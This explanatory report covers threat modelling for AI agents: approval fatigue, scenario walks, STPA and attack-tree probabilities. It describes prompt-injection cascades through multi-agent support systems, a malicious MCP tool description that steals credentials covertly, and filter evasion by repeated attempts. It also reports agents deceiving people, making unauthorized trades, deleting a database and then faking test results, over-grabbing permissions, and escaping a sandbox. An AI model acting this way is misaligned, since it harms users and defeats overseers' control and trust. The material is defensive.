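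Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked on a project set up for the study and might have been more careful with their own code. The decline during a session may partly reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more requests. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers before a team could rely on their approval to stop most dangerous commands.

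Developers' own accounts also suggest that review is patchy. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. People seem to be least careful with this last kind of action, where care matters a great deal because attacks like EchoLeak and Shadowleak send data out through such connections.

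Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't seem to be more careful about approving an agent's actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to do this (70%) than those who didn't (43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions carelessly, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

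More attention would not solve the whole problem, because a request may not contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a routine-looking setup script doesn't show what the script will do, so someone can read the whole request and still approve malicious code.

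Letting users write their own rules in advance may not be better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their requests. According to the summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the participants' own rules blocked less of this overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer, and participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their own interviews and survey that permission systems should distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended.

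A threat model should treat the human reviewer as a component that can fail. Requiring approval may make an attack less likely to succeed, but it does not close the attack path.

### Misled users and missing records

An attacker can also use an agent to mislead its user (T15). In one of OWASP's scenarios, an injected instruction makes a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The user trusts the answer and makes the transfer. The assistant doesn't need access to the payment system, and the bank's records show an ordinary payment by an authorized employee. If the analyst's diagram ends with the assistant's answer, it leaves out the transfer, which is when the money is lost.

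Untraceable actions (T8) make it difficult to find out what happened after any of these attacks. An attacker might exploit weak logging so that the system never records a fraudulent transaction. MAESTRO's playbook lists the opposite method, flooding the logs with so many plausible entries that nobody finds the important ones. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit agents' actions, so many would have few records to search.

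Even a complete list of actions may not be enough. In the bug report example, the log would show that the release agent published a change from the agent that writes fixes. To trace the change to the stranger, an investigator would also need a record of what each agent had read before it acted.

### Harm without an attacker

OWASP is inconsistent about whether misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) involves an attacker. Its summary table describes agents that develop harmful strategies without direct malicious input, but its longer description includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. The table's narrower meaning seems more useful, because goal manipulation (T6) already covers attackers who change an agent's goals. The guide's examples include a trading agent that makes unauthorized trades to meet a profit target. In another, an agent hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely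 claimed to have a vision impairment.

An agent can also do harm by mistake. OWASP reports that in 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a real database after inventing a fake one, then produced false test results that hid the failure. It is hard to say whether the false results were deception or another mistake. The team doesn't have to settle this to prevent a repeat, because OWASP also blames poor separation between the test and production systems, and stronger separation could have protected the real database in either case.

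Anthropic reports similar errors by Claude, its model, during internal use. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. The company's classifier stopped both actions.

OpenAI disclosed a more serious case in July 2026. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, its agents had escaped from a restricted test environment and operated undetected for days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

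### Starting from authority and reach

When the agent itself is the source of the harm, an analyst can't start from an attacker and an entry point, as a conventional scenario does. The analyst can instead list what the owners permit the agent to do (its authority) and what its tools, credentials and network connections make possible (its reach), which may be much more. For each item, the analyst then works out what would happen if the agent's judgement failed.

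For the online shop's agent, part of the list might look like this.

| What the agent can do | Does its job require this? | What could follow if its judgement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Issue refunds | Yes | It refunds the wrong customer, or refunds the same order repeatedly |
| Read any customer's orders | No, only those of the customer it is helping | It includes one customer's address in a reply to another |
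| Save notes in long-term memory | Yes | It records a false rule and applies it for months |
| Open any web address | No, only the parcel-tracking service | It sends customers' details to an unknown site while looking for a parcel |

In the second and fourth rows, the agent's reach exceeds its authority, and the shop can remove the excess without making the agent less useful. Refunds are harder because the agent needs to issue them to do its job, so the shop has to limit how much damage a bad decision can cause.

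The same list is useful for attacks. David C advised judging an injection by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which are the tools on this list. But whether harm comes from an attack or an error still affects how likely it is and how to test for it. An attacker can search for one weak point and try it repeatedly. Errors occur during ordinary work, and Anthropic's failed upload suggests that some occur when an obstacle blocks the normal way to finish a task. An analyst should therefore consider what the agent might do when a tool stops working or a permission check blocks its request.

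The diagram also has to change. Putting the agent inside the same trust boundary as the shop's payment system implies that the payment system can accept the agent's requests without further checks. Drawing a boundary around the agent shows that the shop must verify each of the agent's calls as it would a call from outside.

### Does a threat need an attacker?

OWASP describes threat modelling as analysing a system from an adversarial perspective. A team that took this literally might leave out accidents. In the original definition used for STRIDE, Kohnfelder and Garg counted as threats undesirable events that happen "through malice or otherwise". Under that definition, the Replit deletion was a threat before it happened, whatever made the agent do it.

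STRIDE can also cover many of these cases, because an analyst can classify the effect without knowing the motive. Deleting a database damages integrity and availability, so it counts as tampering or denial of service. Publishing an internal report is information disclosure. Taking an administrator's role is elevation of privilege, and so is entering another company's systems without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

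STRIDE's six categories don't help when an agent stays within its authority but makes a bad decision. The wrong-year bookings by Bishop Fox's travel agent are a threat under STRIDE's definition, but none of the categories would prompt an analyst to look for them. A list of what the agent is authorized to do might, because it would include "book flights".

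## How does a team trace an attack scenario through an agent?

STRIDE-per-element pairs a component with a category of threat, such as a database with tampering. Scenario-driven methods instead analyse a path with an actor, an entry point and a harm. The path can run through any number of components, including ones that would pass review individually. To find an attack like EchoLeak before an attacker does, a team has to come up with such paths, follow each one to its end, and decide when it has enough of them.

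### Unwanted users

Software designers often write use cases, which describe how someone uses a system to get something done. For example, a customer logs in, opens an order and asks for a refund. A misuse case, also called an abuse case, has the same form but describes something the system's owners don't want. For example, a thief logs in with a stolen password, opens the most expensive order and has the refund sent to another card. The team can compare the two cases and look for the step where the system should tell them apart.

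The Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis (PASTA), which Tony UcedaVélez developed in 2012, makes abuse cases part of a longer procedure. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) describe its seven stages in *Threat Modeling: A Summary of Available Methods*. The team sets out the business's objectives, defines the technical scope and breaks the application into parts. It then works out which attacks are likely and links them to known weaknesses and design flaws, using abuse cases to help with the design flaws. Finally, it models the attacks and weighs the damage to the business against possible fixes. PASTA also uses data flow diagrams, so a team can work with both diagrams and scenarios. Shevchenko and colleagues call the process laborious.

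Jane Cleland-Huang's persona non grata technique is much lighter. In *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?*, Cleland-Huang (2014) complained that many teams analyse security only briefly and write requirements that could belong to any project. A persona non grata is a profile of an unwanted user, with motives, skills and goals. For the online shop, it might describe a customer who has noticed that the shop refunds cheap parcels without evidence and who now reports every parcel missing. An engineer with this customer in mind will probably ask better questions than one given only the category "spoofing".

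A team can only profile attackers it has thought of. Shevchenko and colleagues report that the technique gives consistent results and few false alarms but tends to find only some types of threat.

### Five zones and the trust assumed in each

Schneider's workflow is the fullest published example of a scenario-driven method for agents. He published it in February 2026 and has since expanded it to eight steps. He is a practitioner who based the method on his own reviews, and he sells assessments that use it. He reports no test of whether it finds more threats than other methods. In the first three steps, the team produces the scenarios. In the other five, it turns the worst of them into attack trees, chooses controls and challenges the result.

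The workflow divides an agent into five zones, each a place in the agent's loop, to help an analyst work out where malicious data enters, what it triggers and where it goes next. The zones are not threat categories, and Schneider takes his threat names from OWASP. His conference slides give each zone a level of trust.

| Zone | What belongs there | Trust assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Users' messages, emails, retrieved documents, replies from outside services, tool descriptions | None |
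| Planning | Interpreting the goal, dividing it into tasks, choosing tools | None for instructions found in the prompt |
| Tool execution | Database queries, API calls, file access, running code | Only what the current task needs |
| Memory | The conversation so far, intermediate results, long-term storage | Uncertain, because other users or earlier sessions may have supplied it |
| Communication between agents | Messages from other agents | No more than the worst input the other agent has read |

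In the planning entry, Schneider presumably means only instructions that arrive with other content. The entry can't be meant literally, because the developer's instructions are also in the prompt and the agent has to follow them.

An attack has to cross from one zone to another to do much harm, so the slides treat every crossing as a trust boundary and list questions to ask at each one. The table below contains shortened versions of those questions, applied to the online shop's agent.

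| Crossing | Questions | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Input to planning | Does each piece of text keep a label showing its source? Can it act as an instruction? | A complaint says that the refund limit no longer applies |
| Planning to tools | Do the permissions fit this task alone? Does a person approve sensitive actions? | The agent can refund any order, not just the one in the complaint |
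| Tools to memory | Can unchecked results enter long-term memory? | The tracking service's reply goes into the customer's notes |
| Memory to planning | Does stored text show its source? Can old text steer a new plan? | A note from March changes how the agent handles a complaint in May |
| Agent to agent | Can an exposed agent instruct a privileged one? Does the receiver check messages as it would check an outsider's? | None, because the shop has one agent |

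Schneider tells teams that any question they can't answer with "yes" marks a gap, but for several of these questions, such as whether unchecked results can enter long-term memory, the safe answer is "no".

Schneider asks in the slides whether retrieved text can reach the "instruction channel". With current models the answer is always yes because, as Schneider and David C both say, a model receives instructions and data in a single stream. The team learns more by assuming that the model will obey the text and asking what the agent could then do.

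The list also has an input zone but no output zone. In EchoLeak, the secret was leaked through an image in the chat window, and an analyst who checked all five zones could overlook that window, just as Schneider's imagined STRIDE reviewer did. His slides include sending data out under tool execution, with a separate question about whether an attacker can reach any outbound path. A team would benefit from drawing the outputs explicitly.

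### Mapping, entry points and the walk

The team first marks on its architecture diagram which components belong to which zone, how data flows between them and where the trust boundaries lie. Some components belong to more than one zone. A retriever, for example, is a tool when it searches a document collection, but the documents it returns are input. Such overlaps matter because they mark places where outside text enters through a component that looks internal.

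The second step is to list every channel an attacker could use to introduce text into each zone. Schneider warns against stopping at the obvious ones, since tool results, retrieved documents and messages from other agents all belong on the list. He says most teams that draw the map find entry points they hadn't considered.

In the third step, the team picks an entry point and writes down a specific attack, such as an attacker hiding an instruction in a PDF that the agent will summarize. The team then follows the instruction from zone to zone, asking at each step what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what happens if that control fails. The last question takes the team past the first control. A reviewer who stops there, trusting a classifier to block injected emails, never examines the chat window.

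Schneider also advises teams not to propose new controls until they understand the whole path. They can still ask about controls at every step if they record only the ones they already have.

### Goals written as user stories

To trace an attack scenario, a team needs a specific attacker goal. Schneider finds that goals such as "attacker compromises the agent" are too vague to guide the trace, and that workshops which start from them end up listing every control the participants have heard of.

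Schneider's remedy begins with Cleland-Huang's technique, which he extends from people to software. The team profiles each agent as a possible adversary, recording what it can access, what privileges it has, and how it could do harm, either by going rogue or by obeying an attacker who has turned it against its user. Schneider thinks teams tend to forget the second possibility.

The team then writes each goal in the form that product teams use for features: "As a [persona], I want to [goal], so that [impact]." For a customer service system with several agents, the stories might include these:

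- As a fraudster with an ordinary account, I want to change the email address on someone else's account, so that I can reset their password and spend their credit.
- As a hijacked agent that reads customers' messages, I want to copy each message to an outside server, so that my attacker can collect personal details.
- As a rogue supervisor agent, I want to approve requests without showing them to anyone, so that the queue stays short.

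The team uses the persona as a clue to where the attack path starts, the goal as the root of an attack tree, and the impact to judge how serious the attack would be. When the persona is an agent, "I want" is only a way of phrasing the story, since the hijacked agent in the second story needn't want anything.

The form can miss an agent's mistakes, though. Schneider says that a story to which nobody can attach a persona is usually "not a threat, just a worry". That advice is sensible for keeping a workshop focused on attacks, but it would exclude both Replit's deleted database and Bishop Fox's flights for the wrong year. A team could stretch the rogue persona to cover them, but an engineer asked what a rogue booking agent wants will probably think of theft before a mistaken date.

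### A support ticket passes through four agents

Schneider's customer service example uses all five zones. The triage agent talks to customers and routes their requests, so it is the most exposed. The knowledge agent searches documents and past tickets. The transaction agent can change accounts and move money, so it has the most privilege. The supervisor agent coordinates the others, runs the approval step and keeps the audit log.

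Schneider doesn't specify the attacker's exact aim, so this example uses the first story above, in which a fraudster wants to change the email address on someone else's account. The fraudster submits an ordinary support ticket containing a hidden instruction. The table follows Schneider's attack but adds some details and controls to make it concrete.

| Step | Zone | What the agent treats as true | Control that should stop it | If the control fails |
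|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The triage agent reads the ticket | Input, then planning | The hidden instruction is part of the company's guidance on this ticket | Label the ticket as customer text and screen it for instructions | The agent's next message carries the fraudster's request |
| 2. The triage agent passes the ticket on, adding that the customer has proved their identity | Communication | The triage agent has already checked this customer | Treat the message as if the customer had written it, or allow only fixed fields such as a ticket number | The false claim now looks like an internal statement |
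| 3. The knowledge agent finds the genuine rules on address changes and forwards them with the claim | Tool execution, then communication | The claim is background to the question | Keep a label on each passage showing where it came from | A true policy and a false claim arrive together |
| 4. The transaction agent changes the address | Planning, then tool execution | The owner of the account has asked for the change and met the policy | Have ordinary code check that the logged-in customer owns the account, and have a person approve the change | The fraudster can reset the password |
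| 5. The supervisor agent logs the change | Communication | The request came through the approved channels, so it was legitimate | Compare the change with the original ticket | Nobody investigates |
| 6. The supervisor agent remembers the case | Memory | The company accepts changes like this one | Start each customer's case with a clean context, and protect long-term memory from routine writes | Later requests may get the same treatment |

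A team that reviewed only the transaction agent would find that it is allowed to change email addresses and needs that permission. Tracing the scenario shows that text written by a stranger can reach the agent.

Schneider says that no agent in this attack behaves abnormally and that monitoring each one separately would show only legitimate operations. That is true of the types of message they send, but in step 2 the triage agent reports an identity check that never took place. Careful monitoring could catch this, because the ticket and the login records would both show that no check happened. Schneider proposes detecting the attack by comparing the whole sequence of actions with the customer's original request.

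The walk also exposes a weakness in one of his controls. He recommends that the triage agent should not be able to instruct the transaction agent directly. In his article, the malicious text travels through the knowledge agent, so a ban on direct messages would not stop it. In the steps listed in his slides, the triage agent contacts the transaction agent directly, so the ban would work. A team that wrote down only the second version might adopt the ban and consider the problem solved. The restriction has to depend on where the text originally came from, whichever agent delivers it.

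The ownership check in step 4 is probably the most reliable control in the table because it doesn't depend on how any model interprets the ticket. But if the fraudster asked for an undeserved refund to their own account, the check would pass, and the company would need a cap on refunds or some evidence of the loss.

Human approval is harder to rely on, since reviewers get tired. Schneider suggests automatically increasing scrutiny when people approve more than 95% of requests, but Claude Code users approve an even larger share in ordinary use. If reviewers here approved at a similar rate, the extra scrutiny would always be on, and the rate would not show whether they were careless. The team could measure carelessness directly by occasionally planting a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its test.

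### OWASP's examples end where a walk would begin

OWASP's guide to agent threats also contains three worked examples, although its introduction refers to four. They cover eleven threats to an office copilot with access to a user's email, files and calendar; ten to an agent that monitors home security cameras; and nine to an agent that processes employees' expense claims. For each threat, OWASP gives a sentence on the risk and an example or two.

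This format makes it easy to see what an attacker could achieve, but it shows little about how the threats are related. Eight of the copilot's eleven threats include an example that explicitly starts with indirect prompt injection. The attacker then uses it to poison the agent's memory, send out data, corrupt customer records, run code, or mislead the user. An analyst who traced the attack would record one entry point with eight possible outcomes, and would notice that limiting what the copilot does after reading outside text might help with all of them.

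OWASP lists the expense agent's threats separately, but they could form a single campaign. An attacker repeatedly submits slightly altered fraudulent claims, which the agent flags at first but later accepts as normal. The attacker also floods the human reviewers with thousands of trivial requests so that they approve large payments carelessly. The attacker then gets a logging agent to delete the records and another agent to produce false reconciliation reports that hide the missing money. Each threat removes a safeguard that might have caught another. A team that rated the nine threats one at a time would miss this, much as separate ratings would have hidden the danger in Leath and Huang's scan.

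OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same list of threats to systems with several agents. *Case Studies*, a third-party summary of that guide, covers expense processing, the ElizaOS agent framework and MCP. It describes the cases as plausible scenarios, not real incidents, and suggests that teams use them as templates. A template gives a team a starting point, but the harm depends on what the team's own agent can reach.

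### Starting from what must not happen

A team can also work backward from losses to scenarios, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method used in fields such as aviation. The analyst first names the losses that the owners can't accept, and then the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss. The analyst next identifies unsafe control actions, which are commands that could cause a hazard, and finally works out scenarios in which a person or a program would give such a command.

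STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, counts attacks among those scenarios. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent, so fixing a flaw may prevent both.

To get from hazards to commands, the analyst checks each command against four ways it can be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies these to a coding agent, and its analysis covers people as well as the model. An engineer, for example, can cause a hazard by failing to shut down an agent that no longer responds in the chat window, or by shutting down one that is working normally.

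The same four prompts work for the transaction agent's power to change an email address.

| How the command can be unsafe | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't change the address when the owner asks | An owner who has lost their old mailbox stays locked out |
| It changes the address when the owner hasn't asked | A fraudster takes over the account |
| It changes the address too early | The change takes effect before the identity check finishes |
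| It stops too soon | The billing system has the new address and the login system has the old one |

Only the second row needs an attacker, and a workshop that began with hostile personas would probably have found only that one.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent whose three tools list events, change events and send email. In one scenario, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting as it should, but then reveals the appointment in an email explaining the change to the user's colleagues, even though there is no attacker or hostile text.

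To anticipate this, the analyst lists everyone the agent affects, including the colleagues who attend the meeting, and what each of them values. A loss is harm to one of these values. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The colleagues value timely notice, so another is a late update. Doshi et al. then derive two requirements: notices must contain only essential details unless the user authorizes more, and the agent must promptly tell everyone about a change. Meeting the second requirement involves sending the email that could leak private information, so the analyst has to consider both together.

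The drawback of this method is the work of agreeing on losses and requirements. Doshi and colleagues limit themselves to agents with one narrow job, because an agent that can do anything has no clear list of things it must not do. The method therefore suits a calendar agent better than a general office assistant.

### How much did a careful analysis miss?

Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested STPA-Sec in a war game. The system was a swarm of surveillance drones guarding a base, with one human operator and an agent that turned the operator's instructions into commands. A defending team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose safeguards. An attacking team, which didn't have full knowledge of the design, used a modified version of STPA-Sec.

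The two teams named the same four losses, in a different order, and mostly the same hazards. The defenders missed one hazard that the attackers listed, a drone becoming uncontrollable. The attackers then proposed 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to the system, the defenders had not anticipated 11, and 10 were judged at least partly successful.

One of the successful attacks resembles Schneider's cascade. The drones automatically leave their route to investigate ambiguous signals, so the attackers create such signals to draw a drone away from the real intruder. The drone behaves as designed, and the defenders have no safeguard against the diversion. In another attack, intruders dress as friendly troops to avoid an alert, but they fail because the defenders had planned for friendly troops to carry markers that the drones can recognise.

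Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, and 10 of 21 gives that some support. But no comparison team used STRIDE or worked without a method, so the exercise can't show how much STPA-Sec contributed. The outcomes also seem to be the teams' judgements, since they left at least one attack unresolved until someone could test it in practice. The clearer result is that a second team found a good deal that the first had missed, even though both started from almost the same losses and hazards.

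### Too many paths and too little imagination

A team can soon list more attacks than it can trace. For the customer service attack, Schneider's slides list three places to hide the instruction: the ticket's text, an attached file's metadata, or the customer's stored preferences. The instruction can reach the transaction agent directly or through the knowledge agent. Approval can fail because nobody is asked or because a tired reviewer agrees. That makes 12 versions of one attack (3 × 2 × 2), before the team has considered any other attacker goal.

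Many of these versions share steps, so an attack tree can combine them. For the rest, Schneider advises concentrating on scenarios with high impact and high likelihood. For example, a team can examine an attack that needs only an email before one that needs physical access to a data centre.

This is reasonable, but it tends to remove rare and severe harms, and a team usually has little evidence about how likely an attack on a new agent is. A scenario may seem unlikely only because nobody on the team has heard of a case. It would be safer to judge impact first and keep any scenario whose harm the owners couldn't tolerate, however unlikely it seems, though this doesn't help with harms that nobody has imagined.

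One response is to involve more people. *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (2017) proposed collecting profiles of unwanted users from a crowd instead of relying on the project team. A separate attacking team, like the one in the drone exercise, also brings in more people, though fewer than a crowd.

Another approach is to use prompts meant to provoke unusual ideas. In Security Cards, a deck of 42 cards, players consider an attacker's motives, resources and methods and the people an attack might affect. Shevchenko and colleagues report that the cards help people find almost all types of threat but also produce many false alarms, roughly the opposite of what they report for personae non gratae. In 2018 the Software Engineering Institute combined the two in a hybrid method, in which a team uses the cards to generate ideas and then discards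 personas who have no realistic way to attack.

Schneider addresses the coverage problem by checking the finished scenarios against OWASP's threats and MAESTRO's seven layers, and treats anything without a scenario as a gap to investigate. In his slides, he tags the customer service attack with six of the entries in OWASP's Top 10. The other four are tool misuse, supply chain, unexpected code execution and rogue agents. The transaction agent's change of address could well count as tool misuse, but the supply chain entry suggests a new scenario, in which the company that provides the knowledge agent's search tool changes the tool's description.

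Threat lists are more useful after a team has traced a few attack paths in detail, because the team can then use them to find what it missed. A team that starts from the list of 17 threats may write a sentence about each and stop, as OWASP's own examples do.

But a tick on the list means only that some scenario involves that heading. The customer service attack involves MAESTRO's infrastructure layer because the agents run on servers, but the team never considered who else could log in to those servers. The team could also miss a new kind of attack in both the workshop and the check.

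Schneider adds a test that a team can apply without imagining an attack. It checks for Willison's "lethal trifecta", a session in which the agent can read private data, take in text from untrusted sources, and send information out. Schneider advises removing one of these abilities from any session that has all three. Copilot had all three when EchoLeak's email arrived, so the test would have flagged it even if nobody had thought of links or images. However, the test doesn't cover harm that stays inside the company. In the customer service attack, the fraudster can take over an account without the agents sending any private data out.

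## How does a scenario become an attack tree, and what can be calculated from it?

A traced scenario describes one route to a harm. Related routes, like the 12 versions of the customer service attack, share many steps. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and records each shared step once, so the team can see which steps every version needs. The team can also assign numbers to the steps, but these are usually much less reliable than the tree's structure.

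### From a goal to its steps

The security specialist Bruce Schneier brought attack trees to a wide audience, adapting them from the fault trees engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. The root is the goal, opening the safe. Below it are four ways to reach that goal: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so they are joined by OR. An attacker can learn the combination by eavesdropping, but only if the owner says it aloud and the attacker overhears, so those two steps are joined by AND. Steps that need no further division are the leaves.

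Schneier gave each leaf a value and worked up the tree. When the values are costs, an OR node takes the value of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children. In his made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needed no special equipment was a $20,000 bribe to someone who knew the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the attacker would presumably hire thugs to make threats instead, and the cheapest attack would cost $60,000.

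Schneider builds attack trees for agents from his user stories. In one story, an attacker who wrote a malicious MCP server wants a developer's agent to hand over its credentials, so that the attacker can publish backdoored code under the developer's name. Each answer to "what could go wrong?" in the traced scenario suggests a node below that goal.

In the slides for *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider imagines such a server offering a tool that checks a project for outdated packages. The tool's description tells the agent to read the files where developers often keep passwords and keys, and to pass their contents to the tool for a "security audit log". The description cites a compliance rule as the reason and adds that the agent needn't mention this step to the user.

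Suppose that the server runs on the developer's own computer, inside a sandbox that stops it from reading files. The attacker then needs the agent to read the credentials and pass them over, and needs a connection to get them off the computer. A simplified version of Schneider's tree looks like this:

- **Goal: get a developer's credentials** (AND: the attacker needs all four steps)
  - The developer installs the malicious server
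  - Malicious instructions reach the agent (OR: either route is enough)
    - The tool's description contains them at installation
    - The attacker adds them to the description after the developer has approved it
  - The agent can read the credentials
  - The server can connect to the attacker's computer

### Multiplying the steps

If the steps are independent, so that the success of one doesn't change the chance of another, two rules give the probability of reaching the goal:

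- AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR rule works because the attacker fails only when every alternative fails. Adding the success probabilities of two alternatives would double-count the cases in which both would work. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) subtracts this overlap from the sum, which gives the same result as the OR rule.

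The probabilities below are invented, and serve only to show how the calculation works.

| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The developer installs the server | 0.05 |
| Instructions arrive in the description at installation | 0.6 |
| Instructions arrive through a later change | 0.1 |
| The agent can read the credentials | 0.8 |
| The server can connect to the attacker's computer | 0.9 |

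The chance that instructions arrive by at least one route is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.64 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 2.3%.

This is the total over both routes. To find the probability of the most likely single attack, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues take the larger value at each OR node instead of combining the values. Here that gives 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 2.2%. The two figures are close because one route accounts for most of the total. In a tree with twenty equally likely routes, they could be far apart, and a team that looked only at the most likely route would greatly underestimate the danger.

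### Which control helps most?

Suppose the team can add only one control. One option is an egress allowlist, which lists the only addresses a program may connect to. A package checker has to reach the public package registry but little else, so an allowlist might cut the chance of a usable connection from 0.9 to 0.1. The other option is a scanner that checks a tool's description for malicious instructions when the tool is installed.

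| Control | Instructions arrive | Connection possible | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.9 | 2.3% |
| Egress allowlist | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.26% |
| Scanner that blocks 85% of bad descriptions | 0.181 | 0.9 | 0.65% |
| Perfect scanner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36% |
| Allowlist and 85% scanner | 0.181 | 0.1 | 0.07% |

Even the perfect scanner does worse than the allowlist. It examines the description only at installation, so an attacker can get through by changing it later. The allowlist works on a step the attacker needs however the instructions arrive. A team should therefore look first for steps that every path requires, and be wary of spending its whole budget on one branch of an OR node.

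The allowlist can fail too, so its row has 0.1 instead of zero. An attacker may be able to send the credentials through an approved address, as EchoLeak did with the Teams preview service. A team can record this in an attack-defence tree, which extends an attack tree by giving controls their own nodes. The allowlist goes under the connection step, and the misuse of an approved address goes under the allowlist as the attacker's way around it.

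The scanner's figures also depend on attackers not changing their behaviour. In Schneier's example, attackers gave up on bribes as soon as they became expensive. If people writing malicious servers learned that a perfect scanner checked every new description, more of them would start with a clean one and change it after approval. If this raised the chance of a later change from 0.1 to 0.6, the attack would succeed about 2.2% of the time, and the perfect scanner would provide almost no benefit.

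### When one step appears twice

The way a tree is drawn can change the calculated probability of the same attack. Suppose a team drew the two routes as separate attacks, each with its own installation, credentials and connection. The route through the original description would have a probability of 2.16% and the route through a later change 0.36%. Combining them with the OR rule gives about 2.5%, compared with 2.3% in the first calculation.

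The second result is wrong because the two attacks aren't independent. Both need the same developer to install the same server. The error is small here but can be much larger. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example where one step with a cost of 2 satisfies both halves of an AND node. Working up from the leaves counts that step twice and gives a cost of 4. They prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a diagram with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large diagram. They also provide an algorithm that handles shared steps correctly for measures such as cost. A team with a small tree can redraw it so that each shared step appears once.

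### Independence between steps

The probabilities of different steps can also be related. A developer who installs an unknown server after a glance at its README may also be more likely to leave passwords in project files. In that case, 0.8 might be right for developers in general but too low for those who install the server.

For an AND node, the team can estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The product of these conditional probabilities is correct whether or not the steps are independent. For example, the team would estimate what share of the developers who would install this server have credentials that the agent can read. If all of them do, the total rises from 2.3% to 2.9%.

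More complicated dependence between events requires a different kind of model. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) surveys more than 30 related methods, including some based on Bayesian networks, which can represent how one event changes the chance of another. But these methods also require estimates of the dependence, so a team that can only guess at five probabilities will probably not get better results from a model that requires fifteen.

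Whether controls fail independently matters most when a team adds one filter to another. Schneider advises protecting every high-priority node with at least two independent controls. His slides estimate, without citing a source, that a classifier blocks about 85% of injections and a guardrail on the agent's goal blocks about 70%. If the two fail independently, an attack gets past both with probability 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%.

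If both filters are language models, they may well fail on the same input. A request worded as routine compliance work could look harmless to both for the same reason. In the worst case, every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the guardrail, and 15% still succeed. The true figure could be anything up to 15%, and the two separate success rates aren't enough to narrow it down. To find it, the team has to run the same attacks against both filters and count how many pass both.

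A filter is better paired with a different kind of control, such as an allowlist. An allowlist doesn't interpret text, so no wording in the tool's description will make it accept an unapproved address.

### Twenty attempts at an 85% filter

The 85% block rate applies to a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a filter that lets through 15% of attempts, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%.

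In the credential example, the attacker could buy or download the same scanner and test twenty wordings of the bad description before publishing the server. The scanner would then stop the description only about 4% of the time, and the attack's overall probability would rise to 2.2%, almost what it was without a scanner.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A filter that always gives the same answer to the same text will block all twenty copies of a message if it blocks the first. But an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than twenty attempts. The defender can also limit the number of attempts. If the system shuts out a sender after three blocked messages, the chance of getting at least one through in three attempts is about 39%. This limit only works where the defender can see the attempts.

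The repeated-attempts formula doesn't suit the allowlist, because the allowlist's value of 0.1 mostly expresses the team's uncertainty about whether the list contains an address the attacker can exploit. If it contains none, every attempt will fail. If it contains one, an attacker who finds it can use it every time. A team that applied the formula to both controls would make the allowlist look much weaker than it is.

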